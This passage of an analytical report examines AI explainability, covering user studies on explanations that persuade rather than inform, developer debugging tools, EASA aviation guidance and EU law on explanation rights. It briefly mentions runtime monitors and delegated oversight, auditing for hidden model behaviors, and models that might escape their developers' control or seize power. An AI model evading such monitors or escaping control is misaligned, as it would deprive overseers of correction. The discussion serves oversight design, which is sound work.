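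For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full display and compared it with the original. Participants judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. Correct judgments rose from 73% (35 of 48) to 77% (37 of 48). The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they improved only by accepting two more right answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

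Twelve people are too few to rule out an effect on accuracy in either direction. The rise in confidence is still worrying. A plausible reason for it is that the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. A developer could easily make the same mistake with the invoice agent by letting the language model fill in the check mark beside "goods received".

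*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports that many participants missed quick actions while watching an agent work, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and couldn't accurately recall what it had done. Most relied mainly on the agent's stated reasoning. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's actions under the user's goals instead of listing them in order. It also found that people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. Developers may therefore want to show new operators some real failures before they start.

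### How persuasion can look like help

Suppose an agent recommends how to settle each disputed invoice, and 80% of its recommendations are right. The clerk accepts 70% of them, whether they are right or wrong. The clerk settles the other disputes without the agent's help and gets half of those right. The share of disputes settled correctly is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71

Now the developer adds explanations that sound convincing. The clerk accepts 85% of the recommendations, again right and wrong alike:

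0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.755

Accuracy has risen by 4.5 percentage points, although the clerk is no better at spotting a bad recommendation. The agent is right more often than the clerk, so any reason to agree with it more often, even a bad one, raises accuracy. By the same logic, accuracy would rise further if the company removed the clerk and let the agent decide alone.

Suppose instead that the explanations help the clerk tell good recommendations from bad ones, so that the clerk accepts 85% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones:

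| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Disputes settled correctly | Bad recommendations accepted per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 71% | 14 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85% | 85% | 75.5% | 17 |
| Informative explanation | 85% | 30% | 81% | 6 |
| No clerk | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20 |

Only the informative explanation makes the clerk and the agent together more accurate than the agent alone, and only by one point. Its bigger benefit is in the last column, where far fewer of the agent's mistakes get through. This matters most if the agent's mistakes are worse than the clerk's, for example because fraudsters have learned how to fool it. The persuasive explanation raises accuracy but lets more of the agent's mistakes through.

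Persuasion can also lower accuracy. If the clerk were an expert who settled 90% of disputes correctly without help, the persuasive explanation would reduce overall accuracy from 83% to 81.5%.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier research that seemed to show explanations helping people, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the people in their study, so that the two together might do better than the AI alone.

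In one study, 1,626 people recruited online judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% when participants also saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer.

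The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations that argued for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw such an explanation. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be skeptical.

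Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with a language model. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult math and science questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25:

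| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants rated it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, even though a different model wrote it after the AI had answered. They rated the AI's own reasoning helpful only 57% of the time. A company that chose explanations by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that led people to accept wrong answers most often.

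In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw written reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

Showing arguments on both sides looks more promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% is about seven judgments. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for two competing answers and found no significant benefit over showing confidence. A developer could still easily test this with the clerk by adding the best reason to hold each payment, such as "This supplier changed its bank account last week."

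### When checking is easier than doing the work

People sometimes use explanations to catch mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they would gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer without checking.

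Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path from the start to its suggested exit. In small and medium mazes, the explanation made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve by eye, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the explanation.

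The explanation also had to be easy to follow. When the researchers wrote out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), it helped no more than giving no explanation. When they changed the path's color from the point where it went through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

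This account fits Bansal's results well, because checking the highlighted words in a short review takes about as much effort as reading the review. But the mazes were unusually favorable to explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. If the invoice agent misreads a smudged total, the clerk may get a message that everything matches. The clerk needs to see the image of the total beside the amount on the order, which takes a few seconds to check. A well-written paragraph about the payment could take longer to read and still not reveal the mistake.

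### Combining hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare experiments that scored people differently. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

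Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Together they outperformed either one alone when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for human oversight as agents improve, although a company may still want a person there to prevent a rare disaster, which average performance doesn't reflect.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers generative AI and used AI agents for the searching and data extraction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) includes 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation.

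That is encouraging, but this comparison is with people working alone, so it can't show whether the explanations informed people or only persuaded them. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that merely increases agreement will produce the same gain, as it did for the clerk. The experiments with explanations may also differ from those without in other ways that affect the results, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The company could try this by having the clerk confirm bank account changes by phone before seeing the agent's opinion.

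### Developers and investigators

Critics argue that explanations persuade people more than they inform them. One reply is that most of the experiments behind this criticism tested people with little time or expertise, who had to accept or reject an answer. A developer, however, can spend an afternoon on one failure, read the code and test whether an explanation is true.

There is some evidence that explanations help developers. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates recordings of software agents at work. Half read the raw logs. The others used a tool that arranges the log as a conversation, summarizes each message in one sentence, and shows the history of the agent's changes to the code. Participants had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the agents' own programs. Those with the tool succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared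 with two of 12 for those with raw logs. On general questions about what an agent had done, the groups scored almost the same, 67% and 64%.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports larger gains. Ten developers identified the cause of a coding agent's failure 42% of the time from raw logs, 68% with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and 89% with a structured report that included a diagram and suggested fixes. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the structured report names the cause of the failure, so readers could do well by repeating it. The automatic classification behind the reports was right for 26 of 32 failures, and the study doesn't show whether readers noticed when it was wrong.

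Joshi also tested ten people in nontechnical jobs, whose accuracy rose from 18% to 76%. If that result holds up, expertise can't be the only reason explanations help more with debugging. Another likely reason is that everyone in these two studies knew the agent had failed. They had no reason to accept its work, and an explanation could show them where to look. The clerk, by contrast, doesn't know whether any of the day's payments are wrong, or which ones.

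Accident investigators and auditors also usually start from a known problem, so they may benefit in the same way. But this is an inference from small studies of programmers, most of them students or early in their careers. Investigators often can't rerun the agent and may depend on explanations from a manufacturer that wants to avoid blame. A fair test would give investigators records of real failures, some with a convincing but false explanation, and count how often they found the true cause.

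## When in development explainability can be built in

How much an investigator can learn about a failure depends partly on choices the developers made long before it happened. If nobody saved the delivery record as it stood when the invoice agent paid Alder Furniture, no explanation method can recover it. But developers might be able to add a clearer message for the clerk in an afternoon. A company that wants explanations therefore needs to know which features it must request early.

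### From purpose to operation

Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, lists uses for explanations at every stage of a project. According to this guidance from the University of York, developers mostly need to understand how the whole model works, so that they can predict where it will fail and correct it. Users need to understand individual decisions, and investigators need to find out why a particular accident happened. Each stage of the project affects what these people can learn later:

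| Stage | Choice that affects explanations | What developers can add later | What they may be unable to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which decisions the agent makes, and who may ask about them | Messages for new recipients | Why people set the original limits, if nobody wrote it down |
| Architecture | Which decisions ordinary code makes and which a trained network makes | Displays, summaries and tools that answer questions | A readable decision process, without a redesign |
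| Data and training | What the labels and rewards contain, and which versions the developer saves | Heat maps, decision trees and studies of the network's internals | Deleted data, and separate aims that training merged into one score |
| Testing | Whether testers examine reasons as well as results | New tests on saved versions | The secrecy of test cases the developer has seen |
| Release | Who can see the model's internal state and the agent's records | Better instructions and training for users | Access that the vendor's contract doesn't grant |
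| Operation | What the agent records, and how long the company keeps it | New explanations of old records | Anything nobody recorded |

An agent's purpose already affects how hard the agent will be to explain. An agent that only pays invoices against existing orders has few possible reasons to hold an invoice. If it can also negotiate prices and choose suppliers, the possible reasons become open-ended, and more people will have questions. *Transparent AI* (2025) recommends identifying these people and their needs before choosing a model. For decisions that affect safety, medical care or legal compliance, it prioritizes models that people can understand directly. Low-stakes decisions may not need interpretability.

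Developers can easily overlook the labels on the training data. Suppose the company wants to train the agent on 20,000 old invoices marked "paid" or "held". If the clerks also noted why they held each one, the developer can train the agent to flag price, delivery and bank account problems separately, and the clerk's message can include each flag. If they didn't, somebody would have to reconstruct the reasons years later. Ward also points out that interpreting a model can reveal gaps in its data. The developer might discover that the agent has learned nothing about handwritten invoices and still have time to collect some.

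Engineers of conventional aviation software can trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for a neural network, because its behavior comes from the training process and the resulting weights, and the requirements specify neither. Developers can partly compensate by recording the data, the training settings and each version they test, starting with the first serious training run. Any rule against penalizing a model for what its written reasoning reveals also has to start then, because the damage from such penalties is hard to undo.

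*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) distinguishes real-time explanations of a running agent's decisions from "post-action" ones, which come slightly later but are still useful, and from forensic ones. A company can often start with forensic explanations and add faster ones later, because both can use the same record. If it starts with a live display that saves nothing, it will never be able to explain the decisions made in that period.

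*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at Daimler Truck, found that engineers handled explainability requirements ad hoc, and that the resulting difficulties accumulated from one step to the next. The findings are preliminary. They concern how engineers gather, write and check requirements, so they don't rule out making a finished system more explainable.

### What makes a requirement feasible

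An explainability requirement is feasible only if developers know who will receive the explanation and what question it must answer. They also need access to the system's state, concepts the recipient shares, and a way to test the explanation, and the resources required must be acceptable.

It can be hard to predict what people will want explained because autonomous agents sometimes do surprising things. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend consulting representative people from every group that will depend on the explanations. In earlier work, they presented 16 people with scenarios from nuclear sites and asked what information they would want. If nobody can name a recipient or a question, the developer can keep records but cannot yet design an explanation.

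Access to the system's state depends on contracts as well as engineering. The rover's Explainer has this access by design, but a company that rents a language model may get only the model's output, however well it designs the rest of the agent.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of shared concepts. In the study, controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked "relevant aircraft", meaning those that limit what another aircraft can safely and efficiently do. Controllers already think in these terms, so they could check the agents' judgment. One agent, Hawk, marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one might catch up with it. The controllers saw that the faster one was closing at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too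 cautious.

The other agent, Falcon, optimizes the plans of several aircraft together and displays them in full. The controllers saw the benefit of this but found it "a lot to interpret". These findings are preliminary, and the study didn't measure whether the displays improved decisions.

Software engineers also need explanations in the terms of their own work. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an AI that says it rewrote part of a program "for readability", which tells the engineers very little. They can check an explanation that names the duplicated code the AI removed, the tests that protect the program's behavior and the remaining risk.

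The developer also has to be able to check whether an explanation is true, as testers can with the invoice agent's messages. Nobody could easily verify a required statement about whether a model would seize power if it had the chance.

Developers can sometimes reduce the drawbacks of explainability by changing when the agent gives its explanation. A car with half a second to brake can't wait for a passenger to read an explanation, but it can save its sensor data and explain the braking afterward. Other drawbacks are harder to avoid, such as the extra computing power that OpenAI's sparse models needed.

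If one of these conditions fails, the company can ask a narrower question or keep the agent away from decisions that need an explanation.

### Does explainability have to be there from the start?

Luckcuck and colleagues argue that developers should design explainability into a system, as they do with safety and security, instead of hoping to add it during development. The comparison is reasonable, but it isn't evidence for their claim.

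Some post hoc explanations have worked well enough. They helped Hutter and Pradel's programmers find bugs and Shone and Dunlap's auditor find hidden behaviors, and people could guess without a built-in explanation why Tesla's software slowed down for the full moon. In each case, people were looking for a particular kind of fault and had a good record, access to the model or an obvious clue.

Hawk is a mixed case. It doesn't plan beyond its next instruction to an aircraft, so it has no plan to display. The controllers could still compare its past instructions, which any recorder could have listed, with what a competent colleague would have done. They noticed that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, but they couldn't tell why from the list: "we don't understand why it's still being vectored".

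Developers have to decide early what to record, how to keep access to the system's state, and which decisions to keep separate so that each can be explained on its own. They can choose most explanation methods later, and waiting may help because the methods are improving.

Explanations that an operator needs before the agent acts are an exception. For instance, the developer has to design the payment process to give the clerk 30 minutes to stop a payment.

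### How EASA divides explainability

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning that describes in some detail how explanations fit into a system's development. The paper isn't binding, but it gives developers an early idea of what EASA may expect before approving their systems.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Of the four groups it names, three need *development explainability*, which covers a system's inner workings. These are the people who develop systems, those who approve them, and those who analyze what the systems did in operation, such as safety investigators and maintenance staff. The fourth group, which includes pilots and air traffic controllers,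 works with the system while it runs. They need *operational explainability*, which has to suit their task.

The list omits passengers and people on the ground, although the IEEE standard on transparency includes the public. The omission makes sense in guidance for approving aviation systems, but anyone who used the same four groups for an agent that decides on loans would leave out the applicants.

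Issue 2 contains 19 explainability objectives. The last column of this table places them in the stages of a project:

| Objectives | What the developer should do | When the work should start |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | List the recipients other than operators, their needs, and methods that meet those needs | Purpose |
| EXP-04 to 07 | Design the system to indicate its confidence and to detect when its inputs, outputs or confidence are outside set limits | Architecture |
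| EXP-08 and 09 | Record the results of this monitoring and the data needed to explain the system's behavior afterward | Architecture |
| EXP-10 to 16 | Decide which outputs operators need explained, and with what content, detail and timing | Purpose |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanations are valid | Testing |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Prepare operators for warnings from the monitoring, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time to act | Before release |

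EASA suggests ways to meet many of these objectives. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs. Airborne systems need a memory that can survive a crash. An AI that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, when the crew has no time to read an explanation, it can come afterward. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", because it helps them work out explanations on their own.

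EASA's guidance is weakest on whether explanations are true. EXP-17 requires valid explanations, but EASA doesn't suggest a way to show that they are. Its examples of methods for EXP-03 include saliency maps, the heat maps that led researchers to false explanations of Atari agents' behavior. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) raises a related problem, that developers have objectives to meet but no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Developers could fill part of this gap with the kind of test proposed for the invoice agent.

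### How duties vary with authority and risk

Operational explainability depends heavily on the level of AI, which reflects how much the system decides and does without a person:

| Level | Division of work | What operators need explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI adds to what a person perceives | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
| 1B | The AI suggests an option, such as a diversion route, and a person decides | Enough to use the suggestion in a decision |
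| 2A | The AI carries out assigned tasks under full human oversight | Enough to cooperate, including feedback on its decisions and actions |
| 2B | A person and the AI share a goal and can change who does what | Enough to discuss and negotiate a strategy |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person can step in | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B | The AI works without an operator | Nothing, because there is no operator |

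On this scale, the invoice agent would be at Level 2 for the large payments that the clerk can stop, and closer to Level 3 for small ones that nobody watches.

The need for operational explanations rises as people and AI work more closely together, but it disappears when there is no operator. Development explainability remains necessary at every level. It may matter most at Level 3B, where an investigator has no pilot or controller to describe what happened.

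EASA bases the amount of development explainability it expects mainly on *criticality*, or how serious a failure could be. For aircraft systems, Issue 2 uses assurance levels from A, the most critical, to D. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the correct answers, only in components at levels C and D. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no answers, only at level D.

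Criticality is largely independent of the level of AI. A system that only highlights nearby aircraft for a pilot is at Level 1A, but it could be safety-critical if the pilot relies on it to avoid a collision.

### When the black box stays partly closed

EASA expects that developers won't always be able to explain a model fully or provide full *learning assurance*, meaning evidence that they found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new data. In these cases, they have to judge the remaining risk, taking into account the level of AI, its criticality and any experience from real operations. If the risk is too high, they have to add a layer of protection.

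One option is a monitor that watches the AI's output and hands control to a conventional backup system when something looks wrong. Another is a switch that lets the operator turn the AI off.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft on the ground using a camera. Ordinary software could compare the aircraft's position with a map of the airport and stop it before it leaves the taxiway. This check works without an explanation of why the network turned left. The software must get the position from a separate source, however, because fog could cause errors in both systems if they relied on the same camera. EASA therefore notes that the developer may have to show that the protection is sufficiently independent of the AI.

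This is a sensible concession, but EASA lets the extra protection make up only for incomplete explainability or learning assurance, not for gaps in the safety, security and ethics assessments. The protection works only if the monitor can recognize a bad output and the backup can take over safely. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an airplane in flight needs a backup that can keep flying it.

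*Explainable AI* (2026) argues that certifying a system on performance alone leaves people unsure where the results apply and how the system might fail. A monitor can limit the damage from a failure, but it doesn't remove that uncertainty.

### From teamwork to advanced automation

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules. When it opened the consultation, EASA explained that its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contained detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal covered AI-based assistance and teamwork between people and AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the requirements to their effect on safety, so it kept the basic approach of Issue 2. Avionics and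 Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until August 12. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos had pointed out that existing rules gave developers no adequate way to show that reinforcement learning systems comply, and the extension to reinforcement learning fills that gap. Such systems are already fairly advanced. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes one that learned to recommend instructions for aircraft and has completed a qualification in simulation.

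*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby, summarizes the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3. EASA keeps the distinction between development and operational explainability and describes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. Under *remote oversight*, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent system monitors the Level 3 system in place of a person.

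Remote oversight makes good explanations harder to write, because the person overseeing the system hasn't been following events and may have little time to catch up. With delegated oversight, investigators may have to explain both why the first system made a mistake and why the second didn't intervene, so developers have to record what both systems observed and did.

EASA also proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic kinds of failure and not below a set minimum. In Issue 2, EASA had ruled out reducing the assurance level of items within machine learning components. Since development explainability depends mainly on criticality, a system with a lower assurance level might also need less of it. That could be worthwhile for a system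 that prevents many accidents, but the developer should have to measure the benefit under realistic conditions first.

According to mefby, EASA would also allow off-the-shelf models, such as language models, within strict limits on criticality. This fits the feasibility conditions, because an aircraft manufacturer that buys a finished model may know little about its training and have limited access to its internal state.

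### Prototypes and unfinished designs

Requirements can also come too early. If a contract requires heat maps in the first month, engineers may keep a design that suits heat maps even after they find a better one. Researchers may spend weeks documenting prototypes that nobody will use. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports warnings that adapting to EASA's framework may require significant investment, and the industry is assessing whether the costs could slow development.

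A developer can avoid freezing the design by specifying who will receive the explanation, what question it must answer and how it will be tested, but not the method for producing it. EASA's EXP-03 similarly lets developers choose their methods as long as they document them and meet the recipients' needs.

The burden on prototypes is a more serious problem. Suppose adding a good recorder costs $5,000 while engineers are designing an agent and $40,000 once the agent is finished. If one prototype in ten becomes a product, waiting costs an average of $4,000 per prototype, so waiting is cheaper. If one in five does, waiting costs an average of $8,000, and adding the recorder early is cheaper. This calculation leaves out the value of the prototype's own records, which nobody can recreate later.

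Developers can limit the burden by increasing the requirements as an agent gains authority and can do more harm. While the invoice agent works on copies of old invoices and can't reach the bank, saving its inputs, outputs and versions is probably enough. When it starts making suggestions to the clerks, the developer should add explanations and start testing whether they are true. Before it makes its first real payment, it should pass the 59-case test and have a complete recorder. A higher payment limit or a new tool should then lead to another review.

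EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools that aviation organizations use in their work. A tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it must be if people rely on those outputs for safety without such a check.

Raising the requirements later is practical only if developers can produce any development records they are missing. When a machine learning component has to meet a higher assurance level than before, EASA allows them to do this by reverse engineering. This lets them document a model they still have, but they can't recover data they deleted or observations they never recorded.

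A prototype may also start to have real consequences without anyone noticing. An engineer might connect the invoice agent to a real email account for a quick demonstration, and it could then send suppliers promises that the company has to keep. The requirements should therefore depend on what an agent can do, even if its developers still call it a prototype. EASA recommends early, nonbinding technical discussions between authorities and developers to avoid late surprises. These discussions will help only if the authority has people who can spot a problem in an unfinished design.

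Some models could cause serious harm during training, even with no authority to act, if they escaped their developers' control or someone stole them. Explainability requirements for these models should depend on the possible harm rather than on the models' authority, and should apply from the first large training run.

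## What laws already demand

European law requires very little of the invoice agent. The EU's AI Act doesn't classify paying suppliers as high-risk, and Alder Furniture is a company, so data protection law gives it no right to ask why its money is late. If a bank used similar software to decide on personal loans, both laws would apply, and rejected applicants could ask for reasons.

Most existing rules require records, manuals or human supervision, which mainly help regulators and business customers. Only a few entitle the person affected to an explanation of a particular decision.

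### Four articles of the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A software company that sells a loan agent is the provider, and the bank that buys it is the deployer. An annex to the Act, Annex III, lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and judging whether people are creditworthy. Four articles matter most for explanations:

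| Article | Who owes what to whom | When | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds a system that keeps logs, which deployers and authorities can use | Before sale, then throughout the system's life | Logs |
| 13 | The provider gives the deployer an understandable system and instructions | Before sale | Documentation, and outputs the deployer can interpret |
| 14 | The provider makes oversight possible, and the deployer assigns people to do it | Before sale and during use | Working ways to understand, overrule and stop the system |
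| 86 | The deployer gives the affected person an explanation | After a decision | Reasons for that decision |

Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't list what a loan agent's log must contain. A log that left out the options the agent rejected might well comply. The bank must generally keep its logs for at least six months. Unless another law requires it to keep them longer, an applicant it turned down in March could find in November that the log is gone.

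Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. A provider could read this as permission to sell an agent that explains very little, as long as the instructions disclose this. The general duty of transparency must set some limit, but the article does not define that limit.

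Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring operational explainability. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance on it, reverse its decisions and stop it. But the Act doesn't specify how many of the system's mistakes they must catch, so a loan officer who approves nearly all of its recommendations might appear to comply.

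Only Article 86 gives rights to the applicant. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must give this explanation, but it may be unable to if the software company built an agent that doesn't keep the necessary information.

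### When these duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws in November 2025, and that the EU then rushed through the part on AI to postpone the high-risk rules before they took effect. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

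The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in products, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment under the earlier date, so Articles 12, 13 and 14 will not bind the loan agent's provider until December 2027.

Article 86's start date is less clear. The text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions that the EU didn't postpone have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On this reading, applicants already have the right.

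A bank could make two arguments against this. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. Second, if a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterward. This could leave an unchanged loan agent outside Article 86 indefinitely. But few agents stay unchanged for long, and the bank can't be sure whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change, so a cautious bank should prepare now to give explanations.

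The European Commission's guidance *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists agents among the systems whose providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. An applicant will therefore learn that an agent is handling the application, but the duty doesn't cover the reasons for a rejection.

### The €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But the score suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then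 rejected her request to enforce it because it thought the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing new.

The dispute led to a 2025 judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company uses automated processing alone to make a significant decision about them. The CJEU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. By including "actually", the judgment comes close to requiring a faithful explanation.

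The explanation must be concise, easy to follow, and let people understand which of their personal data the company used. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A log would fail for the same reason. The company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. For credit scoring, the Austrian court could accept a contrastive explanation as sufficient, in which the company says how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

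According to the judgment, these requirements exist so that people can exercise their right to contest such decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. An explanation that is true but gives the applicant nothing to dispute would probably not meet the requirements.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the explanation was correct. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's proposal.

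Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

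This is a sensible compromise, because it lets an outsider check the explanation without making the secret public. It works best for a formula that an expert can read. If the score came from a large neural network, seeing the network's billions of numbers would not help a judge understand it. The court would need to test the system, and court staff may not know how.

### One loan agent under two laws

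Suppose Eva applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's agent uses a language model to read her payslips and a trained network to estimate the risk that she won't repay. Ordinary code then refuses any application that would bring the applicant's debt payments above 40% of their income.

Eva earns €3,000 a month, including €600 of regular commission that the language model overlooks. The agent refuses the loan because her debt payments would be €1,150, or 48% of the €2,400 it counted. They would be 38% of her real income.

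Under the GDPR, the bank could tell Eva, "We counted your monthly income as €2,400. We would have approved the loan if it had been at least €2,875." This is a good explanation because Eva can see the mistake and send proof of her commission. It doesn't explain why the model overlooked the commission, and the bank may not know. The judgment doesn't settle whether "the procedure and principles actually applied" include the reason a language model made such a mistake, but Eva can contest the refusal without knowing that reason.

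The bank has a harder problem if the refusal comes from the risk network. It might be equally true that the network would have accepted Eva if she had lived at her address two years longer, or if she had held one fewer credit card. The judgment doesn't specify which change the bank should mention. A bank that wanted to avoid arguments could pick the address, since Eva can hardly dispute how long she has lived there. The developer also has to test whether the stated change would have reversed the decision.

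It may also be unclear which law applies. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the bank might argue that it wasn't automated. But Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. An officer who accepts 99 of the agent's 100 recommendations probably draws strongly on them, but it is hard to say whether one who accepts 70 and investigates the others does.

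Article 86 can help here because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output:

| | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
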